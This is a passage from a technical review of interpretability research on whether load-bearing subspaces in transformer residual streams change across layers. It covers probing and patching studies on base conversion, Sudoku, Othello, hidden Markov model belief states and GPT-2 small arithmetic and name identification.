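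| Masked layers | D-token streams still available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | embedding, after layers 0–8 | 99.83% |
| 0 | after layers 0–8 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | after layers 1–8 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | after layers 2–8 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | embedding, after layers 0–2 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | embedding, after layer 0 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | embedding | 35.06% |
| 0–9 | none | 32.06% |

The 32.06% in the last row is about what a model can score without knowing D. For nearly every number, the test includes one out-of-range position, where the answer is always 00, and some ordinary digits are also zero. Always answering 00 would be correct for 31% of the queries in base 10.

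Masking layers 4–9 barely lowers accuracy, but this doesn't rule out the staged account, in which the D token refines the quotient over several layers and the output positions fetch the finished value. Layer 3 can still read the stream after layer 2, where the quotient is most readable. Masking layers 2–9 is a better test because it hides that stream too. If the staged account were right, accuracy should have fallen close to 32% under this mask, but it is still 91.04% on average and 82.50% in the weakest network.

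This mask would not block an early readout of the quotient, which probes can already decode fairly well after layer 0. The patching experiment in the first section rules out such a readout, because only D transferred along this route. A further patch confirms that the early layers matter. At layer 1 alone, it replaced what the output positions read from the D token with the corresponding read from a source prompt that differed only in D, and 67.63% of answers switched to the source prompt's answer.

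The embedding already contains the digit D, but that is not enough, probably because training shuffled the order of the three inputs. A digit's position therefore doesn't show whether it belongs to N, B or D, and attention in layer 0 first has to connect the digit with the tag in front of it.

The later streams still hold usable information about D. The reads at layers 0 and 1 alone preserve 87% of the accuracy that this route adds above 32.06%, and the reads at layers 2–9 alone preserve 61%. These shares sum to more than 100% because the model can get D at more than one depth, so the early reads are nearly sufficient but not strictly necessary.

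Training only partly explains why probes can read the quotient at a token that doesn't pass it on. Probes also read it well in untrained networks with the same architecture, sometimes nearly as well as after training. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50, so the untrained networks must already combine these inputs in ways that help a probe.

### What masking a route leaves open

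In the test prompts, the D token comes directly before the output marker. Tokens can only attend backwards, so the masked route is the only way for the D token's content to reach the answer. The mask on layers 4–9 therefore shows that the model doesn't need any subspace of the D token's stream after layer 3. The content moves between token positions, which need not change the direction that carries D.

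Masking blocks all directions at once, so it can't identify the subspace that carried D. It also leaves the streams at the output positions intact. Layers 4–9 may do most of the arithmetic at those positions, and the load-bearing subspaces there may shift at every layer. Some shift is likely, because the inputs arrive separately and the stream must end up representing the answer.

Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention links sufficient for the task. Keeping about 20% of the links preserved 93.40% accuracy, and those links carried N, B and D to the output positions by mostly separate routes. The researchers did not work out how the output positions combine the three, so the model may still compute the quotient there. Testing for a handoff would require patching small subspaces for D, the quotient and the answer at the output positions after each layer.

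Larger models also finish moving input information to the last token well before the final layer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) tested three-digit addition in a 32-layer model by zeroing the output of every attention block from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy collapsed when the zeroing started at layer 16 or earlier and was essentially unchanged when it started later. *All for One* (2025) stopped the last token of Llama-3-8B from attending to nearly all other tokens, one layer at a time, and found that layers 15 and 16 were critical. Removing nearly 60 of the 64 heads in those two layers still left 95% accuracy. The second half of the network works mainly on the last token's residual stream, but neither experiment shows which directions of that stream it uses.

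### Changing the board in a Sudoku model

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer with a 576-dimensional residual stream on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, then intervened on specific directions at each layer. A solved Sudoku has each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. Each token names a placement, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1. The model filled 98.4% of cells correctly in new puzzles.

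They fitted linear probes at the marker that ends the list of given digits. The probes covered 243 yes-or-no questions, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, such as whether row 3 already contains a 5. In the middle layers, the probes were correct on all of them. Probes for the digit in an individual cell peaked at 80% accuracy.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they took 300 boards together with the next step of each solution, in which a digit d goes into some cell. Let x₁ be the stream before the placement and x₂ the stream after it. They patched one layer at a time:

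x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (w·x₂ − w·x₁) w

The sum runs over three unit-length probe directions w, one each for the presence of d in the cell's row, column and box. After the patch, the stream should encode d as already present in all three, so the logit for placing it should fall. Before patching, this logit averaged 16.82 and was the model's highest.

| Layer | Drop in logit | Top prediction changed | New top prediction is a legal placement |
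|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The effect is largest in the middle layers. It declines after layer 4, probably because fewer blocks remain to use the changed board, and what earlier blocks added in support of the original placement stays in the residual stream. Repair can't explain the decline, because it would make later patches look stronger.

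Kniazev and Fijalkow refitted the probes at each layer and appear to have used each layer's own probes for patching. Like Jiang's sweep of Pythia, their results therefore don't show that the same subspace is load-bearing throughout the network.

They did apply each layer's probes to the other layers without refitting. Probes from layers 1–3 failed on all later layers, while those from layers 4–7 transferred almost perfectly among themselves. These results form a matrix like the transfer matrix described earlier, but its entries measure how well probes read the board instead of the effect of a patch. They suggest that the model's representation of the board settles around the middle of the network and stays in place through layer 7.

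The change at layer 4 may be less abrupt than it looks. A probe set counts as correct for a digit only if it is right about all 27 rows, columns and boxes, so 95% accuracy on each would give a score of about 25% if the errors were independent. Each probe also has a fixed threshold. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes to later steps of a solution, the score fell toward zero, although the probes still ranked cases with the digit present above cases without it almost perfectly. A similar mismatch between layers could make a direction seem to change when only the typical values along it have changed.

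### How specific the Sudoku patches are

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no random-direction control for this experiment, so the result doesn't meet this report's definition of load-bearing. Such a control would help explain the first layers, where patching at layer 0 lowers the logit by 14 even though probes can't yet decode the board reliably. Part of this drop could be general damage, and part could come from the source of the patch. x₂ presumably belongs to a placement token and x₁ to the marker, and the residual stream in early layers depends heavily on the current token.

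The formula can also move the stream too far, because it corrects along each direction separately and the three directions may not be perpendicular. If each pair had a cosine of 0.3 and the three differences were equal, every component would move 1.6 times as far as intended. The excess could vary from layer to layer, which would distort the comparison.

Near the output, the patch may act on the logits directly. The unembedding vectors of placements that share a row and a digit have a cosine similarity of 0.2, or 0.37 if they also share a box. A probe direction for that digit in that row could easily overlap with the component these vectors share. Multiplying the patch by the target's unembedding vector, with the final normalization included, would show how much of the 19-logit drop at layer 7 comes from this direct effect.

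The last layer does have its own role. When a cell has only one legal digit left, that digit already has the cell's highest logit just before the layer's MLP in 98.77% of cases. Each of 91 neurons in the MLP responds when a particular cell has one legal digit left and raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. On boards with two such cells, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the relevant neurons' activity with its average. The logit of the model's original placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

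The network therefore computes which digit fits a cell before it selects that cell to fill. This is the best candidate in the Sudoku model for a late shift from information about rows, columns and boxes to the choice of a cell. Confirming the shift would require removing the earlier directions and checking whether the neurons still respond.

### Board models that need edits at several layers

Single-layer edits are less effective in transformers trained on move sequences from Othello games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that such a model changed its predictions only when the edits covered enough layers. The paper suggests that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may undo the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the streams at earlier moves still hold the original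 board, which attention can copy back. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the board directions are unimportant there.

The number of layers in the model also matters. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a probe could read the board state from a one-layer Othello model, but editing that representation did not show that the model used it. A four-layer model behaved much like the eight-layer one.

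Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained 8-layer models on two versions of Othello with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. They used activations from all layers together to fit a single rotation from one version's residual streams to the other's. When they applied this rotation at any single layer except layer 8, the model predicted the corresponding moves almost perfectly.

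This shows only that the two versions are related in the same way at different depths, not that either uses a fixed board subspace. For example, the first version could store a fact along e1 in early layers and e2 in later ones, while the second uses e3 and then e4. One rotation could map e1 to e3 and e2 to e4, even though the direction shifts in both versions. Chawla and colleagues also edited individual squares, but they made each edit at all eight layers at once, so those edits don't show which layers depend on which directions.

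A 28-layer language model that chooses moves in a board task shows a clearer late effect. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) replaced the whole residual stream at the answer position with the stream from a board that had a different best move. With this patch at layer 25, the model predicted the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a stream from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing.

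Patching the whole residual stream replaces every direction, so a change of subspace at the answer position can't explain why the earlier patches failed. The later layers probably reread the original board from its tokens and override the patch. The decision may therefore reach the answer position late even if the directions that carry the board don't change.

### Sublayers and compression in grokking models

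A sublayer, meaning one attention block or one MLP, can also be load-bearing. In *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Kang (2026) ablated sublayers in small transformers. In key-value retrieval, where the model returns the value paired with a given key, ablating a few of the sublayers caused most of the damage. In modular addition, where the model adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, no sublayer stood out strongly. The load-bearing subspaces may still be small in both tasks, since many sublayers can write to the same few directions.

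Kang also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a set of streams occupies. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, normalized to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while normalized values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. During grokking, when a network that has already fitted its training data suddenly begins to generalize, the streams in late layers compressed much more than those in early layers.

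Kang's freezing experiment shows that the location of compression can change, so the apparent special role of the late layers may not be fixed. With the weights of layer 0 frozen, the model still learned to generalize, and the compression moved to later layers. Freezing changes what the network learns, so this is different from repair in a trained model. The experiment also doesn't show that a load-bearing subspace shifts between layers, because a stream can compress without changing direction, and the model may depend on only some of the remaining directions.

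When compression is measured also affects how layers compare. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Limiting the rank of these weights in advance never made generalization come sooner on average. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that embeddings kept compressing for at least 10,000 steps after generalization. The two results are compatible because compression can be fastest early and still continue long afterward. A comparison made when the model first generalizes may therefore show which layers compress sooner, rather than which end up most compressed.

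## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

In bracket matching, base conversion and Sudoku, experimenters guess a model's intermediate values by asking how a sensible program would do the task. For data from a hidden Markov model, they can derive these values from probability theory, which specifies the information a perfect predictor needs after each token. Some of that information matters only for predicting tokens after the next one. A transformer can discard it before its output, so its load-bearing subspace could plausibly change with depth.

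### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For example, one such process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit the random bit). An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3.

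Suppose the observer now sees a 0. S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1, so S1 receives 1/3. SR emits 0 half the time and moves to S0, so S0 receives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. S1 never emits 0. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives new probabilities of 1/3 for S0, 2/3 for S1 and 0 for SR. These three numbers are the observer's belief state. In general, if the row vector η is the belief state and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, the update is

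η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The belief state determines the probability of every possible continuation, so an ideal predictor needs nothing else from the past. The probabilities of the n hidden states sum to 1, so the belief state has n − 1 dimensions.

### Where regression finds the beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in 4-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream. They trained the models to predict the next token of a hidden Markov model and ran them on every possible input up to the maximum length of 10 tokens. They calculated the exact belief state b for each input, then used linear regression to fit a matrix W and a vector c such that b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the residual stream at the last token.

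The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, and each state most often emits a different token. Its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the residual stream after the last block. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and shuffling the belief states among inputs destroyed the pattern.

The other process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who does not know where each group of three begins can reach 36 distinct belief states, which span four dimensions. For RRXOR, the regression failed on each layer's stream, including the final one, and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues joined the streams from all layers into one vector.

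The next token depends on more of the belief in Mess3 than in RRXOR. With the settings used for Mess3, the probability of a token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favors it. Beliefs and next-token probabilities therefore determine each other, so a model that predicts well must keep this information through the last layer. The model need not keep it in linear form, because the readout directions give logits rather than probabilities. RRXOR has only two tokens, so the model has only one readout direction for a four-dimensional belief.

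### Two beliefs with the same prediction

In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, a model can lose some information about the hidden state without changing its next-token prediction. After "01", the next bit is always the random one. After "10", the process is equally likely to be in S0, which emits 0, or S1, which emits 1. Both belief states give 50/50 odds for the next token, but they lead to different predictions for the token after it.

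| Tokens so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Shai and colleagues' explanation of the RRXOR result, the model can merge belief states that give the same next-token prediction before the output, because the last block's output affects only the logits at its own position. Earlier layers have to keep those states distinct because predictions at later positions may depend on the difference.

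That second requirement is weaker for a transformer than it sounds. Shai and colleagues point out that the theory applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry everything forward in one state, and that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. At the third token, a transformer can use attention to recompute the order of the first two tokens without reading a belief state stored at the second. A one-layer transformer has to do this because its only attention layer reads the embeddings, so no position can read a belief state computed at another position.

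### A shift, or information dropped where nothing reads it

In the example, the probability of a 1 is

1/2 + (b₁ − b₀)/2

where b₀ and b₁ are the beliefs in S0 and S1. The belief in SR matters only later. Suppose a model stores b₁ − b₀ along e1 and the belief in SR along e2, and later positions read both in the middle layers. Both directions are load-bearing there, but only e1 is at the output. This counts as a shift under the definition used here, since the two subspaces differ. But the later subspace is simply part of the earlier one, and no new direction takes over. It would be a handoff if the blocks computed the prediction from the belief and wrote it along a third direction. The RRXOR regression fits either case.

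An ablation could also miss the role of e2. Removing e2 at the second token doesn't change the prediction at that token but worsens the prediction at the third, so an experimenter who scored only the prediction at the ablated token would find that e2 had no effect at any layer.

No single layer held the whole RRXOR belief in linear form, so the belief could also be spread across layers without its direction changing. A regression on all the streams together can separate what the individual blocks have added. Suppose the stream holds one part of the belief, u, along e1, and the next block adds v − u along the same direction, where v is another part. The stream then holds u before the block and v after it, so recovering both parts requires both layers.

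The combined regression was also easier to fit because four layers of width 64 gave it at least 256 coordinates instead of 64. The cross-validation and shuffling controls that Shai and colleagues describe are for Mess3. They did not intervene on the models, so their results show where beliefs can be read but not whether the models use them.

### How attention builds an approximate belief

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the residual stream at successive steps inside one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The final residual stream again matched the fractal of belief states. The residual stream between attention and the MLP formed a different fractal, which they could also predict from theory.

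An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, and the effect of each token depends on the belief before it. A single attention layer can't do this, since it adds up contributions from all tokens at once. The best it can do is add the correction that each token would justify if it were the only one seen:

constrained belief = Pr(S) + Σₛ [Pr(S | token at position s) − Pr(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state and the sum runs over the positions seen so far. In Mess3, each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x with every further token, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states. The trained attention weights shrank at the same rate.

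In one of Piotrowski and colleagues' settings, x is 0.15 and a single token raises the belief in its favored state from 33% to 60%. If the same token appears three times in a row, the corrections are about 27, 15 and 8 percentage points, which bring the belief to 83%, while the ideal observer reaches only 79%. After a long run of the same token, the belief is 93% and the ideal observer's is 82%. The MLP corrects this overconfidence by stretching and compressing the first fractal into the second.

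When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, and models with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted less well. Models with two heads, which wrote in opposite directions, recovered the full geometry.

In this architecture, the MLP's only input after attention is the constrained belief, so the content of the final belief must come from it. That condition for a handoff is met, but the other, a change of direction, may not be. The MLP could move points within the plane that attention has already filled or write the corrected belief to another plane, and pictures of the two fractals would look the same either way.

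### An outdated coin

In August 2026, a researcher posted an experiment online that tested whether small transformers discard information from the residual stream once it no longer affects prediction. The training sequences contained a random "coin" that affected the hidden state for a while and then stopped mattering. The coin remained readable from the stream long after that.

The researcher then removed the direction that separates the average residual streams for the two outcomes of the coin. This left prediction unchanged once the coin was no longer relevant, but the same kind of ablation sharply raised the loss while the coin still mattered. The increase in loss shows that the method can remove information the model uses. The write-up gives no figures for either effect, and it compares times in the sequence, not layers.

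The model had kept information it no longer used. Similarly, the bracket-matching models of Sharma and colleagues kept a readable depth that could be removed without harm. Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself make the model drop the coin, possibly because attention could recover it from earlier tokens. When narrow models had to track several coins, they lost the oldest first. These results complicate the explanation for RRXOR. A model can lose a distinction it no longer needs, but something else probably has to cause the loss, such as a shortage of space or later blocks writing over it.

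### Patching beliefs in a four-layer transformer

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger causal test in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained 4-layer transformers with a 120-dimensional residual stream on sequences produced by two interacting agents. Each agent has its own hidden states and reacts to the other's actions. An ideal observer can keep a separate belief about each agent, and the trained models represented these beliefs in separate subspaces.

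Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and compared the output with the prediction an ideal observer would make from the altered pair of beliefs. They measured distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

gap closed = 1 − KL(edited output, target) / KL(unedited output, target)

In Ehrlich and colleagues' main experiment, the patches closed about 98% of the gap. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions close to the ideal ones. For reasons the researchers don't know, the method failed on two arrangements that included a process called the simple nonunifilar source. Three of the four patches in those arrangements closed only 69–90% of the gap, and the fourth moved the output 41% further from the target.

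All the patches were applied to the residual stream after the last block. A change there can affect the output only through the readout directions or the scale, so their success shows that the final belief subspace overlaps with the readout, but not which directions the earlier blocks depend on. Probes refitted at each depth recovered nearly all the belief structure after the second block, although the belief about one agent continued to sharpen until the last block. Without patches at those depths, we can't tell whether the subspace moved between them.

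Any such comparison depends on how the subspace is chosen. They first tried the directions from which a probe reads the belief, but these sometimes had little causal effect. They then fitted the regression in reverse, predicting the stream from the beliefs, and patched along the directions in which a change of belief moves the stream. The two subspaces had a mean overlap of only 0.05, close to chance for subspaces this small. This can happen when a probe has to cancel noise, as in the section on brackets, because the direction it reads then differs from the one along which the variable moves the stream. The planes that Shai and colleagues found by regression may therefore differ from the ones their models use, and the angle between such planes at different layers would then be weak evidence for or against a shift.

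Checking whether a probe can read beliefs is also a weak test in these models. In one arrangement, a probe could read both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before the model was trained, compared with 0.998 afterwards. For this reason, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes an untrained transformer as a control and also requires candidate states to have a specific causal effect.

### Interventions at separate layers of pretrained models

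The layer-by-layer interventions were done on much larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six pretrained models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters each, with 20,000-token sequences from an HMM. The models learned to predict the process from the prompt alone, and linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83–0.99.

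They then changed the belief one layer at a time, at up to the last ten tokens of the prompt. Changes in the final third of the layers worked best. The output moved toward the prediction for the inserted belief, and sometimes matched it about as well as the unmodified model matched the prediction for the true belief. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. In a separate experiment, they changed the last 5,000 positions and checked whether later layers held the logarithms of the matching next-token probabilities. In most of the models, later layers restored the original values when the change was made in roughly the first third of the network.

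This pattern could suggest that beliefs become load-bearing late, but it would also appear if later layers repaired damage done at earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues fitted new directions at every layer, so the experiment can't show whether the subspace itself changes. And because next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, a change made at a late layer may act mainly on the part of the belief that is already close to the prediction.

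To separate that part from the rest, Balcells and colleagues changed the belief only in ways that leave the next-token probabilities the same. In the example process, this would mean moving probability from SR equally to S0 and S1. These changes persisted when made in the second half of the network, but later layers often reversed changes made earlier. The models repaired random changes of the same size over a wider range of layers. They therefore treat this part of the belief differently from an arbitrary direction, but Balcells and colleagues leave open whether it influences predictions of later tokens.

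Settling the RRXOR question would require measuring that effect, and no published experiment appears to have done so layer by layer in a small transformer. In a model trained on the example process, one could run the sequence "010" and replace the belief at the second token with the one that follows "10". The model's prediction should change from 0 to 1 if the computation at the third token uses that belief, and stay at 0 if attention recomputes the order from the first two tokens. Repeating the patch at each layer would show where the extra part of the belief is load-bearing, and using directions fitted at one layer to patch the others would show whether it moves. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a related design in a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters. It patches the same 8-dimensional subspaces that its probes read, so readability and causal effect refer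 to the same directions.

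## Addition and indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The patches in the small belief-state models were applied after the last block, where little besides the readout directions can affect the output. Two studies of GPT-2 small, the 12-layer pretrained model from the name-position experiments, also intervene earlier in the network. The first traces how the model adds three numbers. The second, which also covers five larger models, finds that the choice between two names depends on small subspaces at two different tokens and depths.

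### Seven hypotheses about a sum

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", with each number between 1 and 10, until it solved the task perfectly. GPT-2 might add two of the numbers first and the third later, or add all three at once. They wrote seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable P, which is one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Each causal model then adds any remaining numbers to P.

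The seven hypotheses predict different answers after a patch. Suppose the base prompt is 4+2+8 and the source prompt is 3+9+6:

| P | Value of P in the source run | Predicted answer after patching P |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 6 | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| X + Z | 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 18 |

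For each hypothesis, they ran DAS at every layer to find a subspace that behaves like P under patching. They searched the residual streams at all six prompt tokens together, a total of 6 × 768 = 4,608 coordinates. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results.

Up to about layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could patch X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. Between layers 4 and 11, every hypothesis except the total was only partly accurate, with X + Y and Z more accurate than the others. At layer 11, only the total still worked. They attribute the higher accuracy of X + Y to token order, since the residual stream at Y can take in X through attention but not Z, which comes later.

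The total scored 100% at every layer, but this doesn't show that the model has the sum from the start, because a subspace that holds the three numbers separately would also pass. Copying all three from the source run produces the source run's answer. Ten values can differ along at most nine directions, so 27 dimensions are enough to hold all three numbers at the embeddings. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call the hypothesis about the total trivial. Likewise, as long as X and Y are still separate, a subspace that contains both should pass the test for X + Y. The evidence of addition comes instead from the tests for single numbers, which begin to fail.

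The result at layer 11 is unsurprising. If layers are numbered from 0, layer 11 is the last block, so the model must have a finished answer by then.

### Gradual mixture or takeover at one layer

If the model added X and Y within a single layer, the tests for X alone and for Y alone would fail from that layer on. The tests for X + Y and for Z would keep passing until the model added Z, and then both would fail together. GPT-2 small does not show these steps, and no layer in the transition contains a partial sum that has fully replaced its parts.

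An average can change gradually even if every input changes abruptly. Suppose the model merges X and Y at layer 5 for some inputs and at layer 8 for others. When half of the inputs have merged, only a quarter of randomly chosen pairs contain two unmerged prompts, so the test for X alone would succeed on about 25% of pairs, plus some that succeed by accident. This would look like a weak representation of X, although the model still represents X perfectly on half of its inputs.

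Pîslar and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which one layer represents different quantities for different inputs. To test it, they patched at layer 7 between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs, then assigned each input to a hypothesis that worked for it. Combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than any single hypothesis when they required at least 90% accuracy, but not when they required 80%.

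They repeated the analysis on logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", which have 64 possible inputs. The hypotheses first gave different results at layer 10. One combination of two hypotheses covered 88% of the inputs with no failed patches, while neither covered half on its own. Some of this gain comes from choosing the inputs after seeing which patches worked. The answer is also a single bit, so many patches succeed under several hypotheses. Scoring the assignments of inputs to hypotheses on patches not used to choose them would show how much of the gain is real.

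These experiments track how the content of the residual stream changes from separate numbers to their total. They don't track the directions that encode this content, because DAS fits a new subspace at each layer. The search also covers all six tokens, so it doesn't reveal movement between them. For example, a subspace for X could lie at X's own token in layer 2 and at the equals sign in layer 8.

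### Extracting a core from activations and gradients

DAS requires a causal model before the search begins. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, introduced a method that requires only an output to explain, such as the logits or the difference between two of them. Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) works as follows:

1. Record the residual stream at one site for N inputs, subtract the mean, and make each result a row of a matrix H.
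2. For each input, compute the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each output changes as each coordinate of the stream changes. Stack these in a matrix J.
3. Take the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. A singular value is large when the inputs vary along a direction to which the output is sensitive.
4. Map the first r columns of U back to the stream as HᵀU, and turn them into perpendicular unit vectors. The subspace they span is the core.
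5. Keep only the core during a run, then remove only the core. Schiffman calls the core sufficient if the model still performs the task in the first case, and necessary if performance drops to about chance in the second.

Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates of the stream have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0, and a unit change along each changes the output by 0, 2 and 5, respectively. Principal components would pick the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output. The gradient alone would favor the third, which never changes. Multiplying each standard deviation by its gradient gives 0, 2 and 0, so ACE picks the second.

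Schiffman does not use the ablations in step 5 to order the directions, so they are a fairer test than they would be for a subspace trained to pass them. In some experiments, though, Schiffman does use them to set r. The Jacobian also describes only small changes, so it can miss a component that becomes active only after a large change.

Schiffman applied ACE at every layer to subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" and not "are". Interventions at the last token had little effect in early layers, but in the late layers of all six models tested, a single direction controlled the choice. The noun comes earlier in the prompt, so attention has to bring its number (singular or plural) to the last token before any direction there can affect the verb. This could produce the late effect even if no new subspace takes over in late layers. In GPT-2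 Large and Gemma-2, interventions were also most effective on the state after the last block, where one direction is bound to control a choice between two groups of verbs.

### The same content in unrelated directions

In a simpler experiment, Schiffman trained three single-layer transformers, each with a 64-dimensional stream, on a chain of four tokens. Each token repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. ACE found a three-dimensional core in each model. Accuracy was 74.8% with only the core kept, the same as in the intact model, and fell to 24–26% with the core removed, close to the chance level of 25%. This core size is expected, because a choice among four tokens has three readout directions.

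The cores of different models had overlap scores of 0.027 to 0.031. Two random three-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 3/64, or about 0.047, so the cores overlap about as little as unrelated subspaces would. The scores are slightly below chance, but three pairs of models are too few to suggest that training pushes the cores apart.

Schiffman then compared the cores' content with canonical correlations. This method runs two models on the same inputs and finds the pair of coordinate combinations, one from each core, that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among combinations uncorrelated with those already found. The first two correlations were 0.999 for every pair of models, and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96.

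The first two correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because random three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 in a larger set of 12 models. Only the third clearly separates the cores from the controls, with 0.95 for the cores, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for cores from untrained models. The third correlation makes the result good evidence that separately trained models store the same information in unrelated directions, which fits the earlier findings that such models have no common frame.

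A single-layer model can't show a shift between layers, but the two measures together could detect one in a deeper model. If the load-bearing subspaces at two layers had low overlap and high canonical correlations, the model would be representing the same variable in different directions. High overlap would indicate that the directions had stayed much the same. High correlations alone can't distinguish these cases. The comparison would also need the random control, since activations within one model are likely to correlate even more than activations in separate models.

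### Cores that grow through redundancy

The size of a load-bearing subspace can depend on how long the model has trained. Schiffman trained two-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream to add two numbers modulo 53. When the models first generalized to new pairs, the load-bearing subspace had about 15 dimensions. With further training, it grew to about 50.

A model can represent an answer c as a point on a circle:

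(cos(2πkc/53), sin(2πkc/53))

Adding 1 to c rotates the point by a fixed angle. Because 53 is prime, each whole number k from 1 to 26 gives all 53 answers different points, so in principle one circle is enough. Using all 26 circles would take 52 dimensions, close to the size the cores reach. Schiffman concludes that the model spreads the same computation over more and more equivalent circles. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. When Schiffman turned it off soon after the models generalized, the cores stopped growing.

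At epoch 2,000, long after the models had generalized, keeping 10 directions preserved accuracy, but reducing accuracy to about chance required removing 18. Redundant copies should produce this gap. Differences between the smallest necessary subspaces at two layers might therefore reflect different amounts of redundancy. Larger subspaces also overlap more by chance. In a 128-dimensional stream, the expected overlap is 0.12 for two 15-dimensional subspaces and 0.39 for two 50-dimensional ones.

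This growth can be consistent with Truong's finding that embeddings keep compressing long after a model generalizes, although the two seem to conflict. Compression concerns how widely all the activations spread, while a core includes only directions that affect the output.

### Two cores for choosing a name

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the repeated-name task from the earlier patching experiments. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small. Some heads act at the second "John", called S2, and detect that the name has occurred before. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads, read this information from S2 and write to the last token, called END. This steers a third group, the name movers, away from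 "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output.

Schiffman looked for cores in pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. The example above is paired with a prompt in which "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", so the answer becomes "John". The target output was the difference between the two names' logits. The score is AUC, the probability that this difference is higher for a randomly chosen prompt whose answer is the first name than for one whose answer is the second. It is 1 for perfect performance, 0.5 for chance and 0 if the wrong name always gets the higher logit.

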